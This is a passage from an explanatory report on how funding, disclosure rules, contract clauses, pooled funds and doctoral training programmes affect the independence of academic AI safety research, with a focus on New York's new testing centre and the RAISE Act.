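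It is harder to tell whether any company money has reached the centre itself. SUNY credits the $30 million to a group but names only Secunda, while Binghamton University's *Binghamton receives largest academic gift in University history to establish AI center* (2026) credits Secunda alone. Neither mentions a contribution from an AI company. The public cannot tell whether the other donors own shares in one, though the university could publish their names with little difficulty.

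Secunda leads the group that gave the money and chairs Empire AI's board, which is unusual influence for one donor. There is no sign that Secunda has used either position to steer research. Bloomberg has built its own language model for finance but does not compete with OpenAI or Anthropic. Secunda is openly optimistic about AI and wants research to help make it "worthy of public confidence". That hope is reasonable, but it might make some results more welcome than others.

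The state also has mixed interests. Hochul said at the launch that the stakes were "too high to simply take AI companies at their word", which may put some pressure on the centre's researchers to find fault with those companies. But New York also wants to attract AI talent and use AI in its public services, so the researchers could end up testing a system that the governor has just bought. SUNY has announced only one condition for its $25 million, a harmless requirement that Binghamton bring its branding closer to SUNY's.

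Morrisett and the other interim co-director, Jeannette Wing of Columbia, are senior university administrators. The centre's launch announcements and the press coverage do not mention a governing board, a guarantee that researchers can publish without approval, or a limit on company money. A new centre may need time to settle such rules, but agreeing on them would be easier before it has an embarrassing result to publish.

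### What the RAISE Act gives researchers

The centre will also need models to test. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its main duties fall on companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Under the text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, such a company must:

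- publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks;
- summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, including how far it involved outside evaluators;
- send the state regular summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of risks from models it uses internally;
- report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

The company writes all of these documents itself. None of the duties requires it to let an outside researcher examine a model, so the New York centre will have to ask for access as any other university would. A new state oversight office can add requirements, but the examples in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, are about further reporting and publication.

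Earlier versions of the law would have done more. One would have made developers hire outside auditors, but lawmakers dropped the idea. The version they passed in 2025 would have let the state's attorney general see the full text of a company's safety plan, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version lets companies remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish if they explain the cuts and keep the removed information for five years.

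Researchers at the centre may help the state check the frameworks. Hell Gate reports that they will, but Politico, quoted in Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026), says only that Hochul's office "hopes" they will. The state could use the help, since its oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026).

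Even without special access, the centre's findings could have legal consequences. The Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. Suppose a company promises in its framework that its chatbot will not help anyone make a biological weapon, and the centre's researchers get the public version to do so. The attorney general could investigate and seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Against the charge of misleading the public, the company might use the defence that it made the promise reasonably and in good faith. It might also close the researchers' accounts for breaking its terms of service, and the duties in the Act include no safe harbour to prevent that.

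The confidential summaries about internal models may be the most revealing documents. The oversight office can share them with "other governmental entities", a term that might include a public university like Binghamton but would be harder to apply to Columbia or Cornell. The summaries are exempt from New York's freedom of information law, and the office must restrict who sees them. Researchers who read them would probably have to keep what they learned confidential, as Transluce must with OpenAI's internal models.

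The Act contains one good idea for funding independent work. Large developers must pay for the state's oversight of them, in shares set by the Department of Financial Services. A company can't withhold its share because it dislikes what the office has found. The levy covers only the cost of administering the law, so the New York centre still depends on donors and the state budget. But lawmakers could fund university research with a similar levy, provided the companies didn't choose the projects.

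The federal government may try to overturn the RAISE Act first. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, and the White House told Spangler that a patchwork of state laws would undermine American innovation. If a court struck down the act, the centre would keep its researchers and computers, but companies could stop giving New York the documents the centre hopes to check.

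## Which rules for accepting company money protect independence?

A university offered money by AI companies can refuse it. If it accepts, it can require its researchers to declare the funding, write protections into its contracts, or ask the companies to pay into a fund that somebody else runs. Disclosure is the easiest of these rules to adopt, but it helps readers more than it protects researchers.

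### How often academics disclose company ties

The best evidence on whether academics declare their ties to technology companies comes from research on social media. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They searched public records for disclosable ties, defined as funding from, employment by or collaboration with Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within the journal's disclosure period (three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*).

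At least one author had such a tie in 49 per cent of the papers, but only 20 per cent disclosed any link to a company, even counting the authors' affiliations and acknowledgements. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 per cent (about 95) had ties.

Much of this nondisclosure could be honest misunderstanding. The most common tie was past collaboration with a company's employees, and someone who wrote one paper with a Microsoft researcher three years ago may not see that as a competing interest in a study of Twitter. But papers that disclosed their ties and papers that did not had a similar mix of ties, so authors were not just overlooking old collaborations. In their 2025 paper on industry influence, Bak-Coleman and colleagues mention authors who acknowledged a company's funding and still declared no competing interests, which people trying to hide something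 would be unlikely to do.

The 2026 study found no company ties for about four in five of the 1,210 authors. A tenth of the 1,210 accounted for 79 per cent of the years of company funding and collaboration. However, the authors with ties tended to be prominent, and nearly everyone who had published six or more of the papers had at least one tie.

Prominent researchers often become editors and reviewers, so their ties can affect other people's papers too. The study identified 80 academics who edited 167 of the papers. About a third of these editors had ties, and they handled about a third of the papers. None of the published papers mentioned the editor's ties, though some editors may have told the journal privately. Eleven per cent of the papers handled by editors with ties were by those editors' recent co-authors, while the study found no such case among editors without ties. Of 82 reviewers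 who had agreed to be named, 30 per cent had ties.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that about 80 per cent of the papers had a company tie somewhere in their writing or evaluation. A simplified version of the calculation goes like this:

1. Of the 295 papers, 194 had a known tie through an author or editor, which leaves 101.
2. Assume that each of those 101 papers had two anonymous reviewers, and that each reviewer was as likely to have a tie as the named ones (29.9 per cent).
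3. The chance that at least one of the two had a tie is 1 − 0.701², or about 51 per cent, which adds about 51 papers.
4. The total is then 245 of the 295 papers, or 83 per cent.

Their own statistical model gives 79.9 per cent, with a range of 74 to 85. The figure measures contact with companies, not bias, and a paper counts even if its only link is one reviewer with an old Google grant. Reviewers who agree to be named may also differ from those who don't.

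The search also missed many ties. The team checked editors' CVs and found that public records showed only 14 per cent of the years in which a company had funded those editors. The records can't show most gifts, shareholdings and consulting work.

About half of the papers had company ties, and the share was about the same for those on mental health, political behaviour and social networks. Ties were more common in research on why people share misinformation, much of which tests how people respond to false headlines, and less common in research on how platforms work. Companies would presumably prefer the misinformation research, since it draws attention to users rather than products. But the study can't establish whether companies changed what academics studied or just supported academics who already studied users.

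In *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco*, O'Connor (2026), who worked on both papers, reports that academics with company ties have objected to this research, saying that the comparison with tobacco is unfair and that the people at Meta are good researchers. Both objections may be justified, but neither changes the count of undisclosed ties.

### Disclosure in AI safety

None of these percentages applies to AI safety, because the study covers four companies and seven journals, while much AI safety research appears at conferences or online. AI safety researchers may have fewer ties to companies, because anyone can query a chatbot without the developer's help, or more, because so many of them have worked or interned at AI companies. Someone could find out by running the same search on 300 AI safety papers. Until then, a bare statement that the authors have no competing interests deserves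 little trust.

Casper and colleagues criticised the AI policy article *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* for not disclosing five authors' company ties. Four of the five had co-founded companies, including World Labs, Together AI and Databricks. In October 2024 the authors added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations and that all were giving their personal views. Casper and colleagues replied that the note still did not name the companies. Many of the same people published a related journal article in 2025 that listed company roles for at least three of the five. The list took up one paragraph, so disclosing the ties the first time would have taken very little effort.

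Good disclosure is specific. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that authors without ties should say which kinds of ties they don't have. They declare small ties of their own, such as accommodation that Google and Meta paid for at two conferences, and larger ones, such as Microsoft's funding of a research centre that two of them belong to. AI safety researchers could state in a paper that one author was an intern at Google DeepMind in 2024, that OpenAI gave the team $20,000 of model credits, and that no company saw the results before submission.

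Disclosures should also mention any company tools that affected the findings. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, part of a debate about research done jointly with social media companies, argues that peer review suffers when academics don't disclose their reliance on a platform's own classifiers and concepts. The same would apply to a safety team that used a developer's classifier to decide which answers from that developer's chatbot were harmful.

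Specific disclosures also protect researchers who have no ties to companies. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who disputes some popular claims about social media and teenagers, is often accused of taking Meta's money. Odgers (2026), in *No. I was not paid to critique the Anxious Generation*, denies it and says that Meta has never tried to influence what she says in public. When many researchers with company money don't disclose it, the public has more reason to suspect those who have none.

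Journals could do more to enforce their rules. Bak-Coleman and colleagues propose that journals audit old papers, keep a shared database of conflicts of interest and punish serious failures to disclose, if necessary by retraction. In Times Higher Education's *Force researchers to declare tobacco funding, scholars say*, the researcher Legg complains that there are almost as many guidelines as journals and that some don't require editors or reviewers to declare ties. Legg supports a proposal for researchers to list their outside funding on their ORCID profiles, which many already use to list their publications.

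Self-reporting has failed even in medicine, where the rules are older. In an analysis of 62 clinical trial reports from 2017, 81 per cent of the authors had failed to disclose payments from industry (Mesa, *Most Medical Papers Didn’t Disclose Industry Payments*). But outsiders can check such disclosures in the United States, because drug companies must report their payments to doctors in a public database. AI companies could publish a similar list of their grants, gifts and free credits to academics, which journals could compare with what authors declare.

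Even perfect disclosure would not directly protect any of the four freedoms. A professor who discloses a company grant can still lose it after publishing something the company dislikes. Disclosure helps readers judge the work and helps other funders find researchers who have no company money.

### Gifts, contracts and consulting

Companies pay academics in several ways. A gift goes to the university, which promises no particular result in return. Stanford HAI's *Founding Members Program*, for example, uses companies' gifts to support the institute's general work, including faculty, students and data sets. A sponsored research contract pays for a stated project and sets terms for it. Consulting fees go to the professor personally, usually under an agreement the university has not signed.

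A three-year contract with a firm payment schedule may protect researchers better than a gift renewed each year, even though the contract describes the project in detail. The company can't demand anything in return for the gift, but it can decline to renew it after any result it dislikes.

Consulting is the hardest form of company money to monitor. Scientific American's *Does Psychology Have a Conflict-of-Interest Problem?* discusses Jean Twenge, a psychologist who studies differences between generations and founded a business to advise companies on them. Her academic papers did not mention this consulting or her paid speeches. Star psychologists can earn tens of thousands of dollars from a single speech. The example also shows that a financial interest need not favour the product under study, since an expert may earn more by making a problem sound important.

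Consulting is a particular threat to the freedom to speak in AI safety, because a consultant may learn of a flaw in an unreleased model and have to keep it secret. The university could ask to see the agreement before a professor signs it, and could stop professors from evaluating their clients' products.

*What, Me Worry?* (Holman, 2021) reviews research on what happens to academics who work with industry. They generally publish more papers, and in better journals, although consulting does not seem to have this effect. Researchers with industry funding were twice as likely to refuse requests for data or materials, and twice as likely to delay publication. Holman warns that economists who study these partnerships tend to count papers and citations, which don't measure whether the findings are true.

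### The clauses that matter

Suppose a chatbot company pays for a study of how its model responds to users who mention self-harm, and the researchers find that the model's answers get worse in long conversations. Whether the public hears about the finding may depend on a few contract clauses the university agreed to before the study began.

| Clause | Risky version | Safer version | Freedom it mainly protects |
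|---|---|---|---|
| Study design | The company approves any change of method | The researchers decide and inform the company | To choose the method |
| Right to publish | The company must give its consent | The university decides whether and when to publish | To publish |
| Review before publication | The company can comment, with no deadline | The company has 30 days to point out its own confidential data | To publish |
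| Confidentiality | Covers everything learned during the project | Covers listed data but never the findings | To publish and to speak |
| Ending and renewal | The company can stop paying at any time | The company commits to paying until the students finish | To speak |

A veto over publication is the most dangerous of these terms. In the 1990s the maker of Synthroid, a thyroid drug, used one to delay publication of a University of California study for about two years. The study had found that cheaper versions of the drug worked just as well.

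Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) has rejected such vetoes. In HAI's *On Independence and Influence* (2019), co-director John Etchemendy wrote that no outside body set the institute's research agenda, determined its results or decided how it shared them. He wrote this six months after the institute opened, when he believed the public had lost trust in technology companies and even in some universities. To avoid depending on any one source, he planned to raise money from the federal government, foundations, individuals, corporate philanthropy and corporate research grants. That aim was sensible, but the list doesn't show how much each source pays.

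Stanford HAI's *Fundraising Policy* bars donors and sponsors from controlling permission to publish. If a project uses a sponsor's confidential data, the sponsor may get to read the paper first, but only to flag accidental disclosures. HAI does only research that it can publish openly, and it names its corporate donors.

These are strong protections for the freedom to publish, but the policy has gaps. It sets no deadline for the sponsor's review, so a company could delay a paper without objecting to it. After a six-month delay, the model that the paper describes could easily have been replaced. Donors can't dictate research topics, but they can restrict a gift to one area or even one project, so a company can still influence which questions get studied.

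HAI also promises that its members will disclose potential conflicts of interest in all their published research. Fei-Fei Li and Percy Liang, two of the five authors in Casper and colleagues' complaint, belong to HAI. The institute may not count a policy article as research, but if it does, somebody needed to check that its members were following the rule.

Confidentiality clauses need particularly careful wording in AI safety research. A company may reasonably want to protect its source code or its users' conversations, but if the contract defines confidential information as anything the researchers learn about the model, it could cover the finding about self-harm. The company could then demand cuts even though the university had kept the right to publish. The researchers also need written permission for any test that the model's terms of service forbid, because a research grant doesn't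 automatically override those terms.

No clause can make a company renew a grant, so the university needs some money of its own. In an invented example, a company pays for three doctoral students in a laboratory at $75,000 a year each. If the company leaves with two years still to go, the university needs $450,000 to keep them. If the university has 20 such laboratories and one loses its sponsor each year, setting aside 10 per cent of the $4.5 million the companies pay annually would cover the loss. This suggests that a university could afford this protection if sponsors rarely left.

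A limit on company money would also help. One study that Holman cites found that academics' output began to fall once more than 30 to 40 per cent of their projects involved industry. If that is true in AI, a university could cap company involvement at about a third of a laboratory's projects without losing much research. But a single large project could provide most of the laboratory's budget, so the university should also limit the share of the budget that comes from companies.

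### Pooled funds

A pooled fund collects money from several contributors and is run so that no single contributor chooses the projects. A researcher who annoys one company therefore has less reason to fear losing the grant.

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), which studies air pollution, is the best-established example. According to its *Strategic Research Plan* (2025), the American government and the car industry needed research on vehicle emissions that both could trust. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and carmakers from around the world have jointly funded HEI since 1980. *HEI Sponsors* describes their contributions as typically balanced, so about half of the money usually comes from a regulator and half from the companies it regulates. Each side therefore has a reason to object if the other interferes.

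In 2000 HEI published a reanalysis of two large American studies that had linked fine-particle pollution to early deaths. The reanalysis confirmed the link, which was unwelcome to the carmakers that helped fund HEI, but they still fund it 26 years later. One case can't prove that a fund is independent, but it is better evidence than the fund's own promise to be.

HEI's affiliate for oil and gas research has a similar arrangement. Its sponsors include ExxonMobil, ConocoPhillips and the EPA, but they do not select, oversee or review the research, according to HEI Energy's *Sponsors*.

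The AI companies' main pooled fund, the AI Safety Fund, is less balanced. It began in late 2023 and has more than $10 million. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as contributors, along with the McGovern and Packard foundations, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. Some of the philanthropists also have ties to AI companies. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, co-founded Schmidt Sciences.

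The fund has also lost its outside manager. The Meridian Institute, an independent non-profit, ran it when the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, published *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since then. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a "rigorous review process" that chose the second group of projects from more than 100 proposals.

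No single company controls the fund, so it may still protect a researcher who criticises one of the four companies. It offers less protection to someone whose work supports strict regulation of frontier models, because the companies have much the same interest in that question. The forum could reduce this problem by letting an outside body choose the projects again.

The Alignment Project is closer to HEI's design because a public body, Britain's AI Security Institute, runs it. In 2026 the institute announced the project's first grants, worth £27 million in total, for 60 projects in eight countries. The grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and average £450,000, and the institute expected to open a second round in the summer. Cummings (2026) reports in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* that OpenAI committed about £5.6 million and that Microsoft, Amazon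 Web Services and Anthropic also contributed. If all of OpenAI's money went into the first round, it paid for about a fifth of that round.

A pooled fund protects researchers' choice of method and their freedom to publish and speak, if the contributors take no part in grant decisions. It protects their choice of question only within the topics it covers. Companies have reason to pay into a fund for alignment research, which they need for their own products, but a professor who wants to study whether chatbots make lonely people dependent might find no pooled fund that covers the subject.

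Companies may try to influence research questions early. O'Connor describes internal Meta documents released in a lawsuit over harm to children. They discuss a planned review by America's National Academies of social media and young people's mental health. Meta hoped to "greatly shape the nature of the questions they will explore". As a fallback, it considered working with another group and making sure the research excluded Meta's product features. The documents don't show whether the Academies went along with this, but they are a good reason to let people outside the companies write a fund's remit.

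A pooled fund can also worsen industrial selection if it rewards past output, as Holman and Bruner warned about independent funding in general. The fund's reviewers should therefore judge the proposed method and give less weight to papers an applicant published with company support.

### Cutting the ties altogether

Some critics want sequestration, an end to financial relationships between an industry and the scientists who study its products. *The influence of stakeholder interests on safety outcome reporting in psychedelic research* summarises their case: disclosure leaves researchers' motives and relationships unchanged, there is no evidence that it makes them more impartial, and it may sometimes increase public distrust of scientists. In a 2018 analysis, people with a personal interest in an area of research judged other researchers' conflicts of interest in it more leniently. This suggests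 that peer review may be too lenient about conflicts of interest in fields where many reviewers have ties of their own.

Medicine has debated the idea for at least 20 years. *Of Money and Trust in Biomedical Care* (Lexchin, 2007) reports that in 2006 a group of influential American academics proposed that academic medical centres end all practices that could create conflicts of interest. These included drug companies' gifts to doctors, such as trips to resorts to hear about new drugs.

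Universities' strictest funding rules apply to tobacco companies. Several schools of public health, including Harvard's, refuse tobacco companies' money, and some journals won't publish research they fund. Philip Morris International then funded the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which could support scientists who would not take money directly from a cigarette maker. A ban on AI companies' money would have the same weakness unless it also covered foundations the companies finance.

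In AI safety, sequestration would probably do the most harm by reducing researchers' knowledge and access. Governments and foundations could replace many of the grants, since companies seem to fund only a fairly small part of university AI research, but they couldn't replace a developer's permission to examine a closed model. If the ban covered unpaid collaboration as well as money, academics would lose the only way to do some studies. Researchers would also hear less from company staff about which safety methods fail in practice.

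For similar reasons, Bak-Coleman and colleagues reject an "absolute firewall" between companies and universities, even though they are among the strongest critics of industry influence. They advise academics to ask these questions before agreeing to collaborate. Will the company see the results first and be able to withdraw? Has it processed the data in ways that outsiders can't check? Could it do the study without academics, and if so, why does it want them?

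Sequestration would remove the threat of a sponsor withdrawing its money, so it would protect the freedom to publish and speak more than any other rule. It would also stop companies from using grants to influence which questions researchers study. However, it would limit researchers' choice of methods, and it wouldn't help a student who avoids a subject because they hope to work for a company later.

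A narrower ban would keep most of the benefits. A university could bar anyone who evaluates a company's product from taking money from that company or its direct competitors for three years before and after the study. Colleagues who work on theory, or on defences that the companies want to use, could still accept company money. It would sometimes be difficult for the university to decide what counts as evaluating a product. For example, a study of a weakness that all chatbots share could embarrass every company that might fund it, so it would need public money or a pooled fund that the companies don't control.

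## What do interdisciplinary AI safety programmes teach, and who pays for them?

Interdisciplinary training in AI safety ranges from one ethics class in a computer science course to a four-year doctorate. In Britain, public money pays for most of the long programmes. Donors and AI companies pay for the short ones. Most programmes involve companies in some way, though not always companies that build frontier models.

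### The doctoral centre at York

The University of York calls SAINTS, its centre for Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems, the UK's first multidisciplinary PhD programme focused solely on AI safety. York plans to recruit 60 students in five yearly groups of about 12. Each group takes courses together before its members write individual theses. The programme lasts four years full-time or eight part-time, according to *SAINTS CDT*, York's page of answers for applicants. The first group started in September 2024, so its full-time students should finish in 2028.

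The University of York's *PhD in Safe AI (SAINTS CDT)* doesn't require applicants to have a computer science degree, a supervisor or a research proposal, although they normally need a very good degree in a relevant subject. Academics read anonymised applications, then invite the strongest candidates to an interview and round-table discussions, where they judge how well each person collaborates. Successful applicants who can't program attend a boot camp before the course.

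Students agree on a project with their supervisors after they arrive. The project has to suit the team they join and the available data and case studies, some of which come from outside partners. A student's choice of research question may therefore depend partly on what these partners are willing to share.

Courses and teamwork take up much of the first six months. In the University of York's *SAINTS CDT partnership with NATS*, Colin Paterson, who designs the training, says the modules should let students from different disciplines "speak the same language". Phillip Morgan, a specialist in contract law and tort (the law on compensating people for harm), leads the legal training and coordinates the law supervisors. Jenn Chubb, from the sociology department, coordinates training in responsible research and helps students reflect on their placements. Each student writes an 80,000-word thesis.

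York's suggested reading is similarly mixed. It includes *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper co-written by Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, and an article by Simon Chesterman on whether AI could have legal personality. Another paper makes an ethical case for AI voice agents in healthcare.

The research is mainly about keeping autonomous systems safe for as long as they are in use, including when developers retrain them or control passes between a person and a machine. This is a different tradition from alignment research, much of which is about very powerful AI pursuing aims of its own. Ana MacIntosh, who runs the centre's operations, regards AI and robots as advanced tools and is not concerned "that they'll run away by themselves". Students who fear that might find SAINTS an odd fit, although some of its researchers study the danger.

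### Who pays for SAINTS

The main funder is UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the British government's research funding body. In October 2023, it announced £117 million for 12 centres, including York's SAINTS (UKRI, 2023). An equal share would be just under £10 million, or about £160,000 for each of the 60 SAINTS students. The centres' partners, including Google and IBM, were to add £110 million in cash or in kind, such as the use of facilities or staff expertise.

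UKRI offered to cover the full economic cost of the centres it chose. If a partner left SAINTS, students could lose data or a placement, but they should not lose their stipends.

Partners seem to have contributed more in 2023 than in the previous round, in 2018. UKRI's *How we work in artificial intelligence* reports that the 2018 round combined £100 million of public money with £78 million from partners and £23 million from universities. The partners' share would have risen from 39 to 48 per cent. But the £110 million from "all partners" in 2023 may include the universities' own contributions, in which case the share from outside UKRI fell slightly, from 50 to 48 per cent. In-kind contributions are also hard to value, so none of these percentages is very precise.

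Stipends have risen sharply for some students. The University of York's *UKRI funded PhD in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, an advertisement for 2026–27, offers £31,000 a year to home students and £21,000 to international students. In 2025, York quoted a minimum of £19,237. The increase should make a doctorate easier to choose over a job, at least for home students.

### The partners

The University of York's *UKRI AI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems (SAINTS)* lists 35 partners, none of which develops a frontier model. Eight are in software and AI, five in regulation, and four each in healthcare, defence and the car industry. They include Jaguar Land Rover, BAE Systems, the Welsh ambulance service and the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator.

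However, companies have a lot of contact with the students. Partners helped the University of York design the programme to give graduates the skills the partners wanted. Partners also give lectures, supply data, host placements and, where possible, provide mentors, and some expect to hire graduates. York promises prospective partners "business-ready leaders" and invites them to help shape the centre's research goals. Students can also work outside industry, since the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a safety charity, supports secondments to regulators and policy bodies.

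NATS, which runs much of Britain's air traffic control, is a partner with mixed interests. It wants AI to support its controllers, and it needs convincing evidence that a system is safe before it can use it. Sarah Dow, a research manager there, values York's emphasis on safety assurance and wants research with "industrial applicability". NATS would suffer badly from a false assurance of safety, so it has good reason to want honest results. It may have less interest in a thesis arguing that air traffic control should use less AI.

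### One student's project

Prenika Anand joined the first SAINTS group after training as a dentist and studying health administration in Mumbai and digital health at Oxford. Her Oxford dissertation was about whether digital technology could prevent social isolation among older people. In the University of York's *Applying for SAINTS CDT*, she recalls worrying that no doctoral programme would accommodate her mixture of interests. The first month of training in York was "tailored for absolute beginners" in each discipline.

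Anand now studies the psychological harms of AI, especially in assisted living technology for older adults. A voice assistant that reminds someone to take their pills might work perfectly and still leave that person lonelier, if relatives visit less often because of it. An engineer could test the reminders, but it would take a social scientist to measure the loneliness and a lawyer to say who, if anyone, was liable for it. (The example is invented. Anand's public descriptions of the project concentrate on psychology and social care and say little about its technical or legal side.)

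She also created a podcast on ageing and AI safety, which led to a public event in June 2026. According to the York Festival of Ideas' *AI, Care and Psychological Safety for Older Adults* (2026), the other speakers were Dianne Willcocks, who researches ageing, and Margaret Colling, a retired librarian. Colling had served on a panel of 11 citizens that spent four days discussing AI around the time of the British government's 2023 AI safety summit.

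### Engineering and law in the same paper

The centre's published research shows more clearly how engineering and law can be combined. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Ibrahim Habli directs SAINTS, and Morgan is its law lead. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety policies.

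Feakins and colleagues argue that alignment researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. Engineers start a safety case when they begin designing a system and update it until the system is retired. The AI versions mostly cover whether a finished model behaves dangerously in tests before its release. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not just because they don't crash in tests.

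Their alternative has four main steps:

1. Identify what could cause harm, and in what circumstances.
2. Remove the source of harm if possible.
3. If not, make the harm less likely or less severe.
4. Record the remaining risk and who has agreed to accept it.

Suppose a model has learned facts that could help someone build a biological weapon. The training data is too large for the developer to remove every such fact, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and adds further safeguards. It then has to document the remaining risk. A company that only tested the finished model could avoid asking whether it should have chosen different training data.

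Law is relevant to deciding how much remaining risk is acceptable. British safety regulation generally requires a risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets the responsible organisation stop when further precautions would cost grossly more than they were worth. Feakins and colleagues suggest using this principle for AI, but recognise that if a model has even a tiny chance of causing human extinction, the harm could count as infinite. It isn't clear that the principle solves this problem, since no precaution would cost too much if it reduced the chance of an infinite harm.

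The paper's worked example uses evidence published by others, so it shows how to organise an argument but not whether any particular model is safe. The paper's only declared funding is the UKRI grant for SAINTS.

*Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (H, McD and colleagues, 2025), a railway paper with a SAINTS co-author, had more help from industry. It describes an attempt to predict a train driver's next use of the power or brake. A railway professional told the researchers which information mattered most in each situation, such as the speed limit when cruising. In 25 simulated runs towards Newcastle, using this information raised accuracy while cruising from 65–75 per cent to about 80 per cent, and to about 90 per cent when the model also used the driver's previous inputs. The researchers have struggled to reproduce that memory of previous inputs outside the simulator.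 They declare support from Siemens Mobility, which sells rail technology, and cooperation from the train drivers' union, so people on both sides of the argument about driverless trains contributed.

### The centre at King's and Imperial

The Safe and Trusted AI centre, led by King's College London with Imperial College London, is also a UKRI doctoral centre with a four-year programme. Meroño Peñuela (2021) advertised 12 funded places for the following year, so the centre appears to be about the same size as SAINTS.

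STAI CDT's *PhD programme* has a narrower technical focus on symbolic AI, which represents knowledge and rules explicitly so that people can inspect them and, in some cases, prove that a system will behave correctly. Students also learn about ethics and law. York recruits lawyers and philosophers to do doctorates alongside computer scientists, whereas the London centre seems mainly to train AI researchers who know something about law and philosophy.

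Students at STAI CDT also work on language models. STAI CDT reports that one of them, Shahin Honarvar, developed an automatic way to test models that write code. In April 2026, second- and third-year students spent three days with experts on safety problems in the communications sector, according to STAI CDT (2026).

Companies can have closer ties to individual students than they do at York. STAI CDT's *Training the next generation of experts in methods of safe and trusted AI* describes industrial partners that sponsor students and help deliver the training. A sponsored student gets both money and a placement from a company. King's College London has since set up its own doctoral programme, STaR-AI, which it says builds on the UKRI centre.

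### Ethics inside computer science courses

Harvard's Embedded EthiCS teaches ethics within existing computer science courses, so it reaches students who didn't choose to study it. Barbara Grosz, a computer scientist, and Alison Simmons, a philosopher, launched the programme in 2017. Philosophers, many of them doctoral students or postdocs, work with a course's professor to write a module on an ethical problem that arises from the course's technical content. The module is usually one class and an assignment.

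In a course on recommendation systems, for example, students might learn how to maximise the time people spend on a website, then discuss whether that is a good goal. They could try writing down a better one and find out how hard it is to measure. Everyone taking the technical course does the ethics module embedded in it, whereas an optional ethics course would mostly attract students who already cared about such questions.

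The programme has no separate admission, thesis or placement, and its main cost is the philosophers' time. It doesn't need a company's data or permission. But a few hours of philosophy in each course won't qualify anyone to do research on AI safety, and most of the modules are about computing in general. The philosophers may well learn more than the students, since they have to understand a technical subject well enough to teach a class on it.

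### Training in a testing centre

Private donors and the State University of New York (SUNY) fund a new centre at Binghamton University, which plans to train people in the same place it tests AI systems. SUNY's *Governor Hochul Declares NY Will Lead the Nation in AI Science* (2026) describes the centre's mission as independent testing of frontier systems, basic research and training. Students could learn there by attacking a current model and writing up its failures, an exercise few university courses offer.

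The centre is too new to have trained anyone. Because its scientists will stay at their own institutions, students will probably learn mostly in existing laboratories. SUNY describes the scientists as experts in AI safety, security and computer science, and mentions no lawyers or philosophers. Students may still learn some law if the centre helps the state check companies' safety frameworks.

### Short programmes and company fellowships

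MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) pairs people early in their careers with experienced researchers for about three months, and some participants stay longer. A participant could finish a first project while a new SAINTS student was still taking courses. According to Transformer, applications rose about 20-fold in three years, and MATS is now almost as hard to get into as Harvard.

Most MATS participants work on a technical problem that their mentor knows well, though some projects are about policy. The programme has no equivalent of York's six months of shared courses. Its mentors come from AI companies, non-profits, government and universities, so a participant can learn directly from someone at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The SAINTS partners can't offer that. Donors linked to effective altruism pay for much of MATS and much of ARENA, which teaches the engineering skills alignment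 researchers need.

In a company fellowship, the same organisation provides the money, the mentors and often the next job. Anthropic announced its first safety fellowship in late 2024 as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. Fellows received a stipend and a research budget, and worked full-time on safety projects with Anthropic's researchers. Such a fellowship is a good way to learn how a frontier company approaches safety, and it lets the company watch people work for several months before deciding whether to hire them.

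| Programme | Length | Disciplines | Main source of money | Role of companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAINTS, York | 4 years | Computing, engineering, law, philosophy, social and health sciences | UKRI | Placements, data, mentors, jobs |
| Safe and Trusted AI, London | 4 years | Mainly symbolic AI, with ethics and law | UKRI | Sponsorship, training |
| Embedded EthiCS, Harvard | A class or so per course | Philosophy within computer science | Harvard | None needed |
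| New York centre | Not yet announced | AI safety, security, computer science | Private donors and SUNY | Their models are what it tests |
| MATS | About 3 months, sometimes longer | Mainly technical, some policy | Donors | Some of the mentors |
| Anthropic fellowship (2024 pilot) | 6 months | Mainly technical | Anthropic | Money, mentors and possible jobs |

After MATS, people go to companies, non-profits and universities, and some help start new groups, as former participants did with Apollo Research and Timaeus. At least one student from the London centre, Richard Willis, went on to a postdoctoral job funded by the British government's AI Security Institute. York says its graduates will be ready for work in industry, regulation, the public sector or research, but nobody will be able to count how many choose each for at least two years.

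## Can interdisciplinary training protect researchers from commercial pressure?

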